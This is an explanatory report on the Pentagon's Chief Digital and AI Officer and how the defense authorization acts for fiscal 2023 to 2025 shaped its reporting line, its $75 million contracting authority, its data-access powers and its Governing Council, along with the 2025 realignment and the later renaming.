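# The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer in the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2023 to 2025

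## The Pentagon's AI office and how Congress directs it

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads the US Department of Defense's adoption of data, analytics and artificial intelligence. The Pentagon created the post by internal memo in December 2021 and opened its office in February 2022. The office absorbed several older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which had been the department's central AI organization since 2018. Congress then gave the office powers and duties in the annual defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon placed the office under an under secretary in August 2025 and renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in late 2026.

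### The yearly defense bill

Each of those laws is a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets Pentagon policy and organization and authorizes spending on the department's programs. FY2025 was the 64th fiscal year in a row with an NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi 2020) describes the defense bill as a striking exception to a general decline in authorizing spending before appropriating it, and notes that lawyers and reporters treat the bill as "must pass". A member of Congress with a narrow idea about how the Pentagon should manage AI can therefore try to add it to a bill that almost always becomes law.

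The FY2025 NDAA authorized $883.7 billion and listed dollar amounts by account, but an NDAA does not provide money. Budget authority, the legal power to commit funds, comes from separate appropriations acts, which other committees write. The authorized amounts have historically been a fairly reliable guide to what Congress later appropriates. Still, Congress can authorize money it never appropriates, or give an office a new task without funding it.

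The cycle normally starts in February with the President's budget request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings on it, and the Pentagon sends over packages of proposed legislation. Each committee then drafts its own bill, starting in the subcommittees. A subcommittee's chair presents a draft (the "mark"), and members amend it and vote on sending it to the full committee, which amends it again before the floor debate. The Senate committee does most of this in closed session, so it is harder to trace who wrote a Senate provision. Negotiators drawn mainly from the two committees traditionally settle the differences, and both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the President.

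Within the bill, a lot hangs on one verb. If the Secretary of Defense "may" do something, Congress has granted a power, and the Secretary breaks no law by leaving it unused. "Shall" creates a duty. In section 232 of the FY2022 NDAA, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2021 Edition* (2021) reprints, Congress provided that the Secretary "may" run a pilot program of data repositories for AI developers. A year later Congress struck the word "pilot", changed "may" to "shall" and demanded a briefing by July 1, 2023, as the text in AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) shows. (AGORA is a database of AI laws.)

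Deadlines let the committees check whether the department has done what Congress required. Section 226 of the FY2022 act gave the Secretary 180 days to review possible uses of AI across the department and set performance objectives, then another 120 days to report the findings. Congress can also require a briefing, which is less demanding than a report. Some reports are recurring. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019), a subcommittee draft of the FY2020 bill, listed a "biannual" report on the JAIC, and Congress enacted such a requirement and later extended it from 2023 to 2026. None of these provisions carries a penalty for lateness, so the committees rely on the next hearing and the next year's bill to press for compliance.

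Each committee usually publishes a report alongside its bill, and can use this report language to direct a named official to do something by a certain date. These instructions are not part of the enacted law and are not legally binding. Officials generally obey them anyway because they regard them as a mandate from Congress, according to a second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), on navigating the NDAA.

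### Section 238 and the JAIC

The office's legal origin is section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA, enacted on August 13, 2018. Congress required the Secretary to establish activities to coordinate the department's AI work and, within a year, to designate a senior official primarily responsible for coordinating the development and demonstration of AI and machine learning. The CDAO is now this "Section 238 official". A law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018), lists the official's duties: a strategic plan for adopting AI, contact with companies and universities, support for work on AI-based threats, rules for classifying AI activities, and ethical and legal policies for AI in operations. The official also had a year to complete a study of the technology and its military uses.

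Section 238 defines AI in five overlapping parts. It covers systems that act without significant human oversight or learn from data, systems for tasks that need human-like perception or planning, systems designed to think or act like a human, techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task, and systems designed to act rationally. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, notes that this breadth lets the senior official oversee very different programs without arguments over whether they count as AI. But ordinary automation may qualify too, so a program manager can call a conventional system AI to win funding. Dalton also notes that the definition sets no thresholds, including for how much human oversight is "significant".

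A subcommittee draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515* (2018), would have had the under secretary for research and engineering set up an AI policy and oversight council. The U.S. Senate's bill instead had a section with the same title as the later section 238. The enacted version made one official responsible for coordination.

The Pentagon founded the JAIC almost seven weeks before section 238 became law, though accounts of this period often credit the section with creating it. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says the Pentagon established the center "pursuant to" the act, but it also dates the founding memo to June 27, 2018. Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer (CIO), was more careful in December 2018, when he told a House subcommittee that the center's formation "dovetailed"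 with section 238. As first enacted, the section required an official and a set of activities, and the Pentagon itself chose to create a joint center.

The JAIC began small, under the CIO. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan's memo assigned it to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and to run large projects of its own in areas such as predictive maintenance and disaster relief. It had nearly 30 people by that December's hearing, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). James Langevin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled that he had complained that June of a "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI at the Pentagon, and he welcomed the center as progress.

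A year later, the arrangement looked weak. The JAIC's director had asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization, for an independent assessment in the spirit of the study that section 238 required. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 68 interviews in the Pentagon and other federal agencies and 34 in industry and universities. They concluded that the department had failed to give the JAIC the visibility, authorities and resources it needed, which made success "exceedingly difficult". The JAIC sponsored the study and stood to gain from that finding, which calls for some caution. But they also found that the department's AI strategy had no baselines or metrics for judging progress, and that the military services' central AI organizations had unclear mandates too. Their first recommendation was to match authority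 and resources to the mission of spreading AI across the department, and one of their two options for doing so would probably have needed help from Congress.

### The memos that made the CDAO

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the founding memo on December 8, 2021. It created the CDAO from February 1, 2022, reporting to the deputy secretary and through the deputy to the Secretary, and set June 1 as the latest date for full operation. Three existing bodies came under the new official on different terms:

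- The JAIC disappeared into the new office, which became its legal successor.
- The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists that had answered directly to the department's top leaders, gained the CDAO as an intervening supervisor.
- The Chief Data Officer became "operationally aligned" with the office but kept reporting through the CIO, because a provision of the FY2020 NDAA required it.

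Hicks's February 1 memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), made the CDAO responsible for leading strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI, removing internal barriers to their adoption, and building digital infrastructure and services for Components (military departments, combatant commands and defense agencies). The CDAO would also choose proven tools for use across the department and provide digital support in a crisis. The memo added the comptroller's analytics office, which housed the data platform Advana, to the CDAO's organization. The CDAO also inherited access to all Pentagon data, special hiring authorities, and the JAIC's acquisition authority, the power to make and manage its own contracts.

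A second memo of the same day, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), divided responsibilities between the CDAO and other senior officials. The CIO kept cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks. The under secretary for research and engineering kept policy for basic research through developmental prototypes, and the CDAO took over from operational prototypes onward. The CDAO also got the lead on policy for Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for safe and ethical systems. These roles overlap because an AI system still needs research after it reaches the field and depends on the CIO's networks, so nearly every line in the memo came with an instruction to coordinate.

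Hicks could move staff and delegate powers by memo, but she could not override the statute governing the Chief Data Officer's position, so in February she directed the CDAO to draft a legislative proposal for Congress. Congress, meanwhile, had assigned several new jobs to the JAIC's director in the FY2022 NDAA, enacted on December 27, 2021, nineteen days after Hicks announced the JAIC's successor office.

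Section 212 of the FY2023 NDAA amended twelve existing provisions, mostly to replace the JAIC or its director with the Section 238 official, and removed the requirement that the Chief Data Officer report through the CIO. A catch-all clause redirected any other mention of the JAIC in federal law or guidance. Section 212 does not use the title "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer" and instead gives the powers to whomever the Secretary designates. As late as June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), by a House member from North Carolina, proposed writing the title into section 238 and adding new duties to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

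The CDAO's permanent charter took effect more than two years late. The February 2022 memo called for one by June 1, 2022, but Hicks approved the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024) effective November 18, 2024. The charter cancelled the earlier memos and the Defense Digital Service's separate charter, and it named the CDAO as both Section 238 official and Chief Data Officer.

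### The subcommittees and the 2022 hearing

The main House forum for the office is the Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation. In 2022 it was called Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired it that year, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was ranking member (the minority party's leader on the panel). After Republicans won the House that November, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin took the chair in 2023 and held it until he left Congress in April 2024, with Ro Khanna of California as ranking member. The Senate counterpart is the Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity. Joe Manchin of West Virginia chaired it from 2022 through 2024, with Mike Rounds of South Dakota as its senior Republican.

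The CDAO first appeared before Congress on May 18, 2022, at a hearing of Langevin's subcommittee. The permanent appointee, Craig Martell, had not yet started, so John Sherman testified as both CIO and acting CDAO, alongside the principal deputy CDAO, Margaret Palmieri. The transcript, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers less than an hour, and a good part of it concerns cloud contracts, contractor cybersecurity and the radio spectrum, which were the CIO's responsibilities.

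Langevin pressed hardest on how Sherman's two jobs were divided. Most of the CDAO's duties had previously belonged to the CIO, and Langevin asked who was revising the old policies that still named the CIO. Palmieri answered that a working group was going through more than 40 founding documents. He also said the office had found about 21 working groups with some oversight of its subjects and was reducing their number. Langevin then asked whom the CDAO would deal with in the military services, which had CIOs but no natural equivalent of a CDAO. Sherman said it would work with the service CIOs and data officers for now. He said that much, but not all, of the services' AI governance ran through their CIOs, and that "we need to tighten that up".

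Banks called the new post a wise move but, with Martell not yet in place, expected no real value from it for months. He asked how the office would get AI into warfighting at scale. Palmieri said that much of the budget for 2022 and 2023 was going into shared computing, tools and data policies, and that teams of experts were going out to the combatant commands. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, worried that Russia and China would not hold their AI weapons to American ethical rules. He urged work on an international agreement and compared the moment to the Geneva Convention. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, wanted assurance that the office's five contracting vehicles were not just more bureaucracy, especially for small firms. When Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, asked about staffing, Palmieri replied that the office had about 250 people, more than half of them technical.

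### The three acts

Congress finished the FY2023 act seven months after that hearing. The table lists the main sections on the CDAO in each of the three laws, including those that use the older label "senior official for AI". The section titles in the table use the abbreviations AI and CDAO where the acts spell out the words.

| Act | Public law | Signed | Main CDAO sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 NDAA | 117-263 | December 23, 2022 | 212, Clarification of role of senior official with principal responsibility for AI and machine learning; 1513, Establishing projects for data management, AI, and digital solutions |
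| FY2024 NDAA | 118-31 | December 22, 2023 | 1521, Control and management of Department of Defense data; establishment of CDAO Governing Council; 1541, Modification to acquisition authority of senior official with principal responsibility for AI and machine learning; 1542, AI bug bounty programs; 1544, Plans, strategies, and other matters relating to AI |
| FY2025 NDAA | 118-159 | December 23, 2024 | 1533, Cost budgeting for AI data |

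## The office's rank, buying authority and budget powers

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) spent its first two and a half years under the Pentagon's chief information officer. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, Congress required the center to report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and let it sign its own contracts. The contracting authority is still in force, but the reporting requirement lasted slightly less than two years.

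### The direct line to the Deputy Secretary

Section 232 of the FY2021 act, as reprinted in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), required the JAIC's director to report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority", so no CIO or under secretary could come between them. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the defense news outlet C4ISRNET in December 2020 that this reporting line meant AI would stay a priority whatever the incoming administration reorganized.

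Congress limited the requirement to two years from enactment, until the start of January 2023. It would continue only if the Deputy Secretary decided to extend it and notified the defense committees at least 30 days before it expired.

The JAIC ceased to exist before then. Section 232 defined the center to include "any successor", so the requirement plausibly passed to the CDAO in February 2022. Hicks's founding memo cited the same law, section 238 as amended, as the basis for placing the new office under the Deputy Secretary. Congress had already ordered the JAIC moved out from under the CIO eleven months earlier, though the Congressional Research Service describes the memo as the step that moved the office.

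In section 212 of the FY2023 act, Congress rewrote section 238(c), which contained the direct reporting line. President Biden signed the act just over a week before the two years ended.

| | 238(c) after the FY2021 act | 238(c) after the FY2023 act |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who must receive AI roles | Under secretaries for research and engineering and for acquisition and sustainment; JAIC director; officials in each military department and in defense agencies; others the Secretary chooses | The same list without the JAIC director |
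| Reporting line | JAIC director to the Deputy Secretary for two years | None |
| Way to extend it | Notice from the Deputy Secretary to Congress | None |

The rewrite removed the direct reporting line from the law. The catch-all clause in section 212 could not preserve a paragraph that Congress had deleted, and neither could a notice from Hicks. The deadline for a notice fell about three weeks before the signing. It is unclear whether Hicks sent one, but any extension would have depended on the deleted paragraph.

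Congress probably did not intend a demotion. AGORA summarizes section 212 as technical amendments, and the drafters may only have been removing a paragraph that concerned a defunct center and was days from lapsing. Still, they could have written the same guarantee for the CDAO but did not. People outside the Pentagon had little reason to notice, because the CDAO kept reporting to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025.

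Section 212 kept the twice-yearly report to Congress on the office, which is now required through 2026 and must cover the office's investments in its own initiatives. The FY2021 act had widened the report to include the Pentagon's work on AI standards and the later careers of service members who had done a tour at the center. That act had also created a board of advisors. The Secretary appoints its members from outside experts, and they must meet at least once a quarter. Section 212 attached the board to the CDAO's office and moved the end date of the board's annual reports to Congress from 2024 to 2026.

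### The $75 million cap

Before 2021, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) usually had to award contracts through either the General Services Administration, which is the government's central purchasing agency, or the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said in May 2020 that this was slowing the center down, C4ISRNET reported.

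The House bill included a provision to remedy this, and the Senate bill did not, according to the negotiators' note in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, a page on a federal contracting website. The Senate accepted the provision with edits, and it became section 808.

The original text, in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808*, required the Secretary to delegate to the director the contracting powers of the head of an agency. The director's staff would include an acquisition executive to supervise purchases and negotiate agreements with other parts of the Pentagon. On acquisition matters, this executive was subordinate to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The Secretary also had to supply at least 10 full-time employees from the department's existing staff, with skills such as software engineering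 and cost analysis.

The Pentagon could not use this authority until 30 days after sending Congress a plan, and it had to demonstrate a capability bought this way by March 15, 2022. The director could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts under the authority from fiscal 2021 through 2025, and could sign no new ones from October 1, 2025. The $75 million is a limit on spending from the office's existing money, though it is easy to mistake for a grant in C4ISRNET's report, which described the act as authorizing up to that amount for the director.

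The FY2023 act changed the names in section 808 and left its limits alone. The larger revision came a year later in section 1541 of the FY2024 act, which appears in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E* (2023). Congress made four changes:

- The office must have at least 10 full-time employees for this work "at any given time". Under the old wording, the Secretary could arguably have complied by supplying 10 people once.
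- The authority now runs through fiscal 2029, with October 1, 2029, as the new cutoff for signing contracts.
- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 30 days, until January 21, 2024, to send Congress a plan for delegating and using the authority. The 30-day wait before the Pentagon could use it disappeared from the text.
- The CDAO had 90 days, until March 21, 2024, to demonstrate a capability delivered under the authority. The CDAO also had to explain how the office could use its own buying powers and those of other federal bodies, with an inventory of the requirements and funding involved.

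Congress had already asked for a plan and a demonstration in the FY2021 act. It asked for both again almost three years later, which suggests that the committees wanted more use of the authority than they had seen.

The cap stayed at $75 million. Section 1541 changed only the years in the sentence that sets the cap, and the AI subtitle of the FY2025 act does not amend section 808. A higher cap, such as the $125 million sometimes cited, would have to come from another law.

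How tight the cap is depends on how much the office has to spend, and none of these sections sets its budget. If the office had $300 million for new contracts in one year, an invented figure, it could sign $75 million worth under section 808 and would have to place the other $225 million through an organization with its own contracting authority, as the JAIC did before 2021. The cap therefore limits the office's independence more than its total purchases. It is still small by Pentagon standards, at less than a hundredth of one percent of what the FY2025 NDAA authorized. Five new contracts of $15 million, the size at which the JAIC's coordinating role began, would use it up. Congress set the cap in 2021 dollars and has not indexed it, so inflation will have reduced its value by 2029.

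### Other Components' AI budgets

Most of the Pentagon's AI spending is in programs that the CDAO does not run. Congress addressed those programs' budgets in section 1533 of the FY2025 act, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D* (2024). The problem was that a program office may budget for an AI model but leave out the cost of the data needed to train and update it. For instance, a system that finds vehicles in drone footage needs thousands of labeled images at the start and new ones whenever the vehicles or the terrain change.

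Section 1533 gave the CDAO 180 days, until June 21, 2025, to develop a plan for getting these costs into program budgets, in consultation with the under secretaries for acquisition and sustainment and for research and engineering. The plan had to do five things:

- assess current programs with AI components, including where their training data comes from and what it costs
- estimate the data costs that no program of record (a program with an established place in the Pentagon's budget) yet covers
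- estimate the cost of preparing data, including tagging and labeling it and protecting government data from unauthorized use during training
- line up budget milestones with the main design decisions in each program
- set out a method for including data costs in the lifetime cost estimates of future programs

The Secretary had 90 days from the plan's completion to begin carrying it out. Congress also required annual briefings on implementation until 2027. The first was due on the same day as the plan, before implementation had to begin.

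The CDAO therefore writes a budgeting method. Program offices could follow it and still underfund their data, and section 1533 would not let the CDAO send the budget back. Sections 212 and 1541 do not give the CDAO that power either. The FY2024 act lets the Governing Council, a body of senior officials under the CDAO, review AI funding, which is a much weaker power than approving or blocking a budget.

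The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's version of the FY2027 NDAA, contains a stronger provision for the Principal Cyber Advisor, the Secretary's chief civilian adviser on cyber matters. The military departments and the relevant defense agencies would have to send the adviser their proposed cyber budgets before the comptroller saw them. The adviser would certify whether each budget was adequate, and by March 31 each year the Secretary would have to tell Congress which ones had fallen short and what to do about them. The provision would not give the adviser a veto, but a service that underfunded its cyber forces would have to expect Congress to hear about it. Sections 212, 1541 and 1533 create no similar pressure for AI.

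### The 2025 move under Research and Engineering

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo placing the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Section 238 no longer required a direct reporting line, so Feinberg could restructure the office without asking Congress. In the memo, he presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan. He said it would put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official, tie research more closely to fielding, and settle who looked after and paid for the department's main AI platforms. He also promised to preserve the office's statutory responsibilities.

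The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Its briefing quotes Jack Shanahan, who thought the Pentagon's intentions hardly mattered: "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Other critics expected more bureaucracy between the office and the troops who would use its tools. A practical worry is that the CDAO needs cooperation from military services that control their own data and money, and has less bargaining power two steps from the Secretary than one step away.

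Supporters answered that the old structure had separated the people who built AI from the people who fielded it. Andrew Mapes, then the acting principal deputy CDAO, gave the fullest defense in May 2026, in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said that the move had made AI "more prominent" and let the office work faster, partly because it no longer had to run its own business office. Michael had meanwhile cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six and kept AI on it. The office had also launched GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to generative AI, as one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's January 2026 AI strategy.

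Mapes worked under Michael and was unlikely to say anything else in public, but the projects are real, and Shanahan's prediction of neglect looks too strong. It is harder to credit the reorganization for the seven projects, because they came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy, and an office with the Secretary's attention can do well from almost anywhere on the organization chart. A direct line to the Secretary matters most when the Secretary cares less about AI, as Sheppard argued in 2020. Hegseth's attention also seems not to have reached every part of the office. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that by February 2026 the office had filled only three of 10 authorized positions for overseeing responsible AI.

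The move also left the office in the awkward position of answering to two under secretaries. The CDAO reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, but section 808 makes the office's acquisition executive subordinate to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment on purchasing.

The Defense Innovation Unit also once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, and senior officials reportedly felt that this had "impeded its influence". In section 913 of the FY2024 act, Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggested in December 2025 that Congress could consider the same for the CDAO, or ask its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to compare the alternatives. A statutory reporting line may not fully protect the office's position, since Federal News Network lists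 the Defense Innovation Unit among the organizations that Michael consolidated in 2025 despite section 913. But it would at least require a Deputy Secretary to go to Congress before changing the CDAO's formal rank.

### The new name and the later bills

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles, and the Pentagon then renamed the CDAO's organization the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new vocabulary does not change existing AI rules without legislation. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said that its programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

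The legal duties also continue, because section 238 does not depend on the official's title. But sections 1541 and 1533 name the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, and the executive order could not amend them, so the statutes and the Pentagon now use different names for the same job.

The website redesign that followed may matter more to Congress than the name, because committees that depend on briefings and hearings to enforce their deadlines need to know whom to call. Vincent found that by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes, where earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who ran the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built command-and-control platform that is the office's best-known program. An anonymous source said that its director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post and that several other senior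 jobs were empty.

The FY2026 NDAA does not seem to have changed the office's rank or name, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that it has a subtitle on AI. The office still sat under Michael in May 2026, after the act became law, and Harrigan's June proposal to write the title into section 238 would have been unnecessary if the act had already done so. Harrigan's amendment would require the Secretary to report on the CDAO's performance, including any deficiencies in the office's structure, but it does not specify whom the CDAO reports to. It also defines the CDAO to include any successor the Secretary designates, so the Pentagon could keep changing the title.

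The Senate's FY2027 bill could affect the office's rank more. Effective January 20, 2029, it would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also serve as CIO and Principal Cyber Advisor. *FY27 NDAA Highlights*, a summary by the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ, says this official would also oversee the CDAO. That would give the office its third superior in four years and put it back under the CIO, where the JAIC started. The evidence for this change is thin, because the bill's clause on transferring functions and staff covers only the CIO and the Principal Cyber Advisor, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's highlights of the bill mention only those two roles.

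The House bill would not create such a post and only encourages the Pentagon to review how it organizes cyber and information technology, according to Federal Budget IQ. Both committees finished their versions in June, three months before the order that led to the new name. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no text agreed between the chambers, and without an agreed text neither committee's bill could change the office's rank or name in law.

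## Data access, AI adoption orders and the governing council

Most of the data the CDAO needs for AI belongs to other parts of the Pentagon, and the officials in charge of it usually outrank the CDAO. In section 1513 of the FY2023 act, Congress ordered the Deputy Secretary to make those officials share it. A year later, Congress gave the CDAO its own legal claim to the data and made the CDAO the head of a council of senior officials.

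### The orders in section 1513

*FY2023 NDAA, Section 1513* (ETO AGORA, 2022) directs the Deputy Secretary to set up "priority enterprise projects" for data management, AI and digital tools, and to decide who runs and pays for them. The projects must serve both business efficiency and warfighting. Congress named no projects and set aside no money for them.

The Deputy Secretary must also hold the head of every Component accountable for five things:

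- making the Component's data available under Hicks's May 2021 memo "Creating Data Advantage", following a plan that the Component head and the Deputy Secretary have both approved
- taking measurable steps to hire and keep people with data and AI skills
- getting the Component to use the data practices, cloud computing and test environments that the same two officials have approved
- listing each year, for the Deputy Secretary's approval, the programs that should use AI or advanced analytics
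- protecting AI systems and their data from attack, including through red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses

Component heads therefore help set the standards they have to meet. A reluctant head could offer a narrow data plan, which the Deputy Secretary would have to accept or reject. Congress attached no penalty for failing to meet the standards. The Deputy Secretary could already give Component heads orders on the Secretary's behalf, so the main change was that Congress required the Deputy Secretary to use that power on data and AI and to report the results to Congress.

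Section 1513 gives the CDAO a small role. Before new software can run on a military network, an official has to review its security and grant an "authority to operate". Congress told the CDAO to write a plan for reforming these approvals so that new tools could reach operational use quickly, but set no deadline for it. The assignment was awkward because the 2022 memos had left cybersecurity with the CIO, whom section 1513 does not mention.

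The under secretary for personnel and readiness had to work with the CDAO on career paths and job categories for data and AI specialists. The Deputy Secretary had to set a department-wide goal for adopting AI, with metrics and milestones, and brief the defense committees every year. The first briefing was due by June 21, 2023, and the briefing requirement ended on December 31, 2025. The orders to the Components have no end date.

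Congress mostly assigned AI for cyber operations to officials other than the CDAO. *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (ETO AGORA, 2022) made the head of US Cyber Command and the CIO jointly responsible for a five-year roadmap for adopting AI in the department's cyber forces. The roadmap was due by September 19, 2023, and they had to coordinate with several officials, including the CDAO.

### Access to Component data

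Section 1521(a) of the FY2024 act, in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521*, authorizes the CDAO to "access and control", on the Secretary's behalf, any data that a Component has collected, acquired, accessed or used. The 2022 memos had already given the CDAO access to all Pentagon data, but a later Deputy Secretary could have withdrawn it with another memo. The statute is harder to undo, and it adds the word "control" without defining it. Control could plausibly include deciding who else may use a dataset, or where and in what format a Component keeps it.

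The statute limits the power to Components as section 1513 defines them, which excludes the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The CDAO must also use the power in a way "consistent with" section 1513. That phrase could mean that the CDAO can take only the data that a jointly approved data plan already releases, or that the CDAO can take any data that such a plan does not rule out. The broader reading seems more likely, since under the narrower one section 1521(a) would add almost nothing to the earlier law.

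For example, the CDAO might want the Army's helicopter repair records to train a model that predicts which parts will fail. The Army is a military department and therefore a Component, so the CDAO can ask for the records in the name of the Secretary of Defense. If the Army command that holds them refuses, the CDAO cannot penalize it and has to appeal to the command's superiors. The Secretary of the Army, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of Defense can each tell the command to comply. The Deputy Secretary is also required to hold the Army's leadership accountable for sharing data. Since the 2025 realignment, the CDAO has normally gone through the under secretary for research and engineering to reach the Deputy Secretary.

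Section 1521(a) does not override other laws, so even under a direct order, privacy rules would still protect personal details in the records, and classification rules would still restrict a file that showed how many helicopters were fit to fly. A manufacturer's contract might also limit how the government can use its technical data. If the manufacturer does some of the repairs itself and never gives the Army the results, section 1521(a) does not cover those results, because the Army has not collected or used them.

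Section 1521(a) lets the CDAO seek data, but section 1523, reprinted in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023), makes the CDAO responsible for getting data on "foreign key terrain and relational frameworks in cyberspace". Congress did not define the phrase, but "key terrain" is a military term for ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it, so the phrase presumably means important foreign networks and the connections between them. The CDAO must inventory the data that the Components, including the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, hold on this subject, improve the essential parts, and ensure that the data is accessible for planning cyber operations and for warning of military action.

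This data could easily include information about Americans, so the section has more safeguards than section 1521(a). The CDAO must work with the Pentagon's senior privacy and civil liberties official. Congress also specified that the section gives the department no new authority to acquire data, including commercially available data. The CDAO must brief the defense and intelligence committees twice a year, starting by April 20, 2024, with no end date.

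### The Governing Council

Section 1521(b) created the CDAO Governing Council to oversee policy on the "responsible, coordinated, and ethical" use of data and AI. It is separate from the Responsible AI Working Council, a lower-level group set up under a 2021 memo. The CDAO heads the Governing Council, and its other members are:

- the Joint Staff's directorate for communications and computer networks, known as J-6
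- the under secretaries for acquisition and sustainment, research and engineering, intelligence and security, and policy
- the CIO, the director of administration and management, and the director of the office that analyzes program costs
- the top acquisition official of each military department

(The enacted text calls one member the under secretary for "Research and Evaluation", a post that does not exist, but it is clear whom Congress meant.)

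The comptroller has no seat on the council, although the council's duties include reviewing AI funding. The combatant commands, which use AI in operations, have no seat of their own either. The CDAO chairs the council, but its members include four under secretaries, one of whom now supervises the CDAO. The CDAO can therefore set the agenda but will find it hard to overrule other members.

Congress gave the council ten duties. It must:

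1. streamline how the department is organized for AI
2. coordinate better with the defense industry on AI governance
3. issue and oversee guidance on ethics and on reducing unintended bias
4. keep recommendations for the operational use of AI up to date
5. review AI program funding, as far as the CDAO considers necessary, for compliance with the department's AI policies
6. give periodic updates on the adoption of AI
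7. issue guidance on who may have access to data, models and testing infrastructure
8. run a department-wide education program on data and AI
9. keep a scorecard on the department's "data decrees", the data-sharing rules in Hicks's 2021 memo
10. take on other duties it considers appropriate

The seventh and ninth duties could help the CDAO most with data. If the Army holds back its repair records, a scorecard would show the Army's acquisition chief and four under secretaries how the Army compares with the Navy and Air Force. General guidance on access would also spare the CDAO from arguing over each dataset. But most of the duties are to advise, report or issue guidance, and streamlining the organization is a large task for a council that may meet only twice a year.

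The council must meet at least twice each fiscal year, which would mean at least six meetings by the end of September 2026. Its first report to the Secretary and the defense committees was due by June 19, 2024. It must report again at least every 18 months, so a second report was due by December 2025. Congress did not require the council to publish its reports or any record of its meetings, so the committees can check whether it is doing its job much more easily than the public can.

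### Manchin, Rounds and the Senate bill

The council seems to have been added on the Senate floor. The Armed Services Committee reported its bill on July 11, 2023, and the table of contents in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) lists a section on the CDAO's management of data assets but none on a council. The bill the Senate passed on July 27 included the council as section 1725, according to the *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *Inside the Senate NDAA*, from the trade publication MeriTalk, places the provision in a package of amendments from Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader.

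Schumer told the Senate on July 18 that the managers' package, a bundle of agreed amendments, included an AI amendment he had worked on with Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich. He called it an early step on AI legislation (Congressional Record, 2023). It is unclear whether the amendment included the council.

The clearest link to individual members is a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3004* (2023), which Joe Manchin introduced on October 3 with Rounds as cosponsor. The two led the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee. Their bill contains both the data power and the council, and section 1521 follows it almost word for word. The bill gives the CDAO "the authority, but not the requirement" to access and control data, while the final act uses "may".

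S. 3004 cannot have been the original source, because the Senate had passed its defense bill more than two months earlier. LegiScan's *US SB3004* (2023) shows no action on S. 3004 after its referral to committee. Manchin and Rounds may have introduced it to put their names to the text while the two chambers were negotiating.

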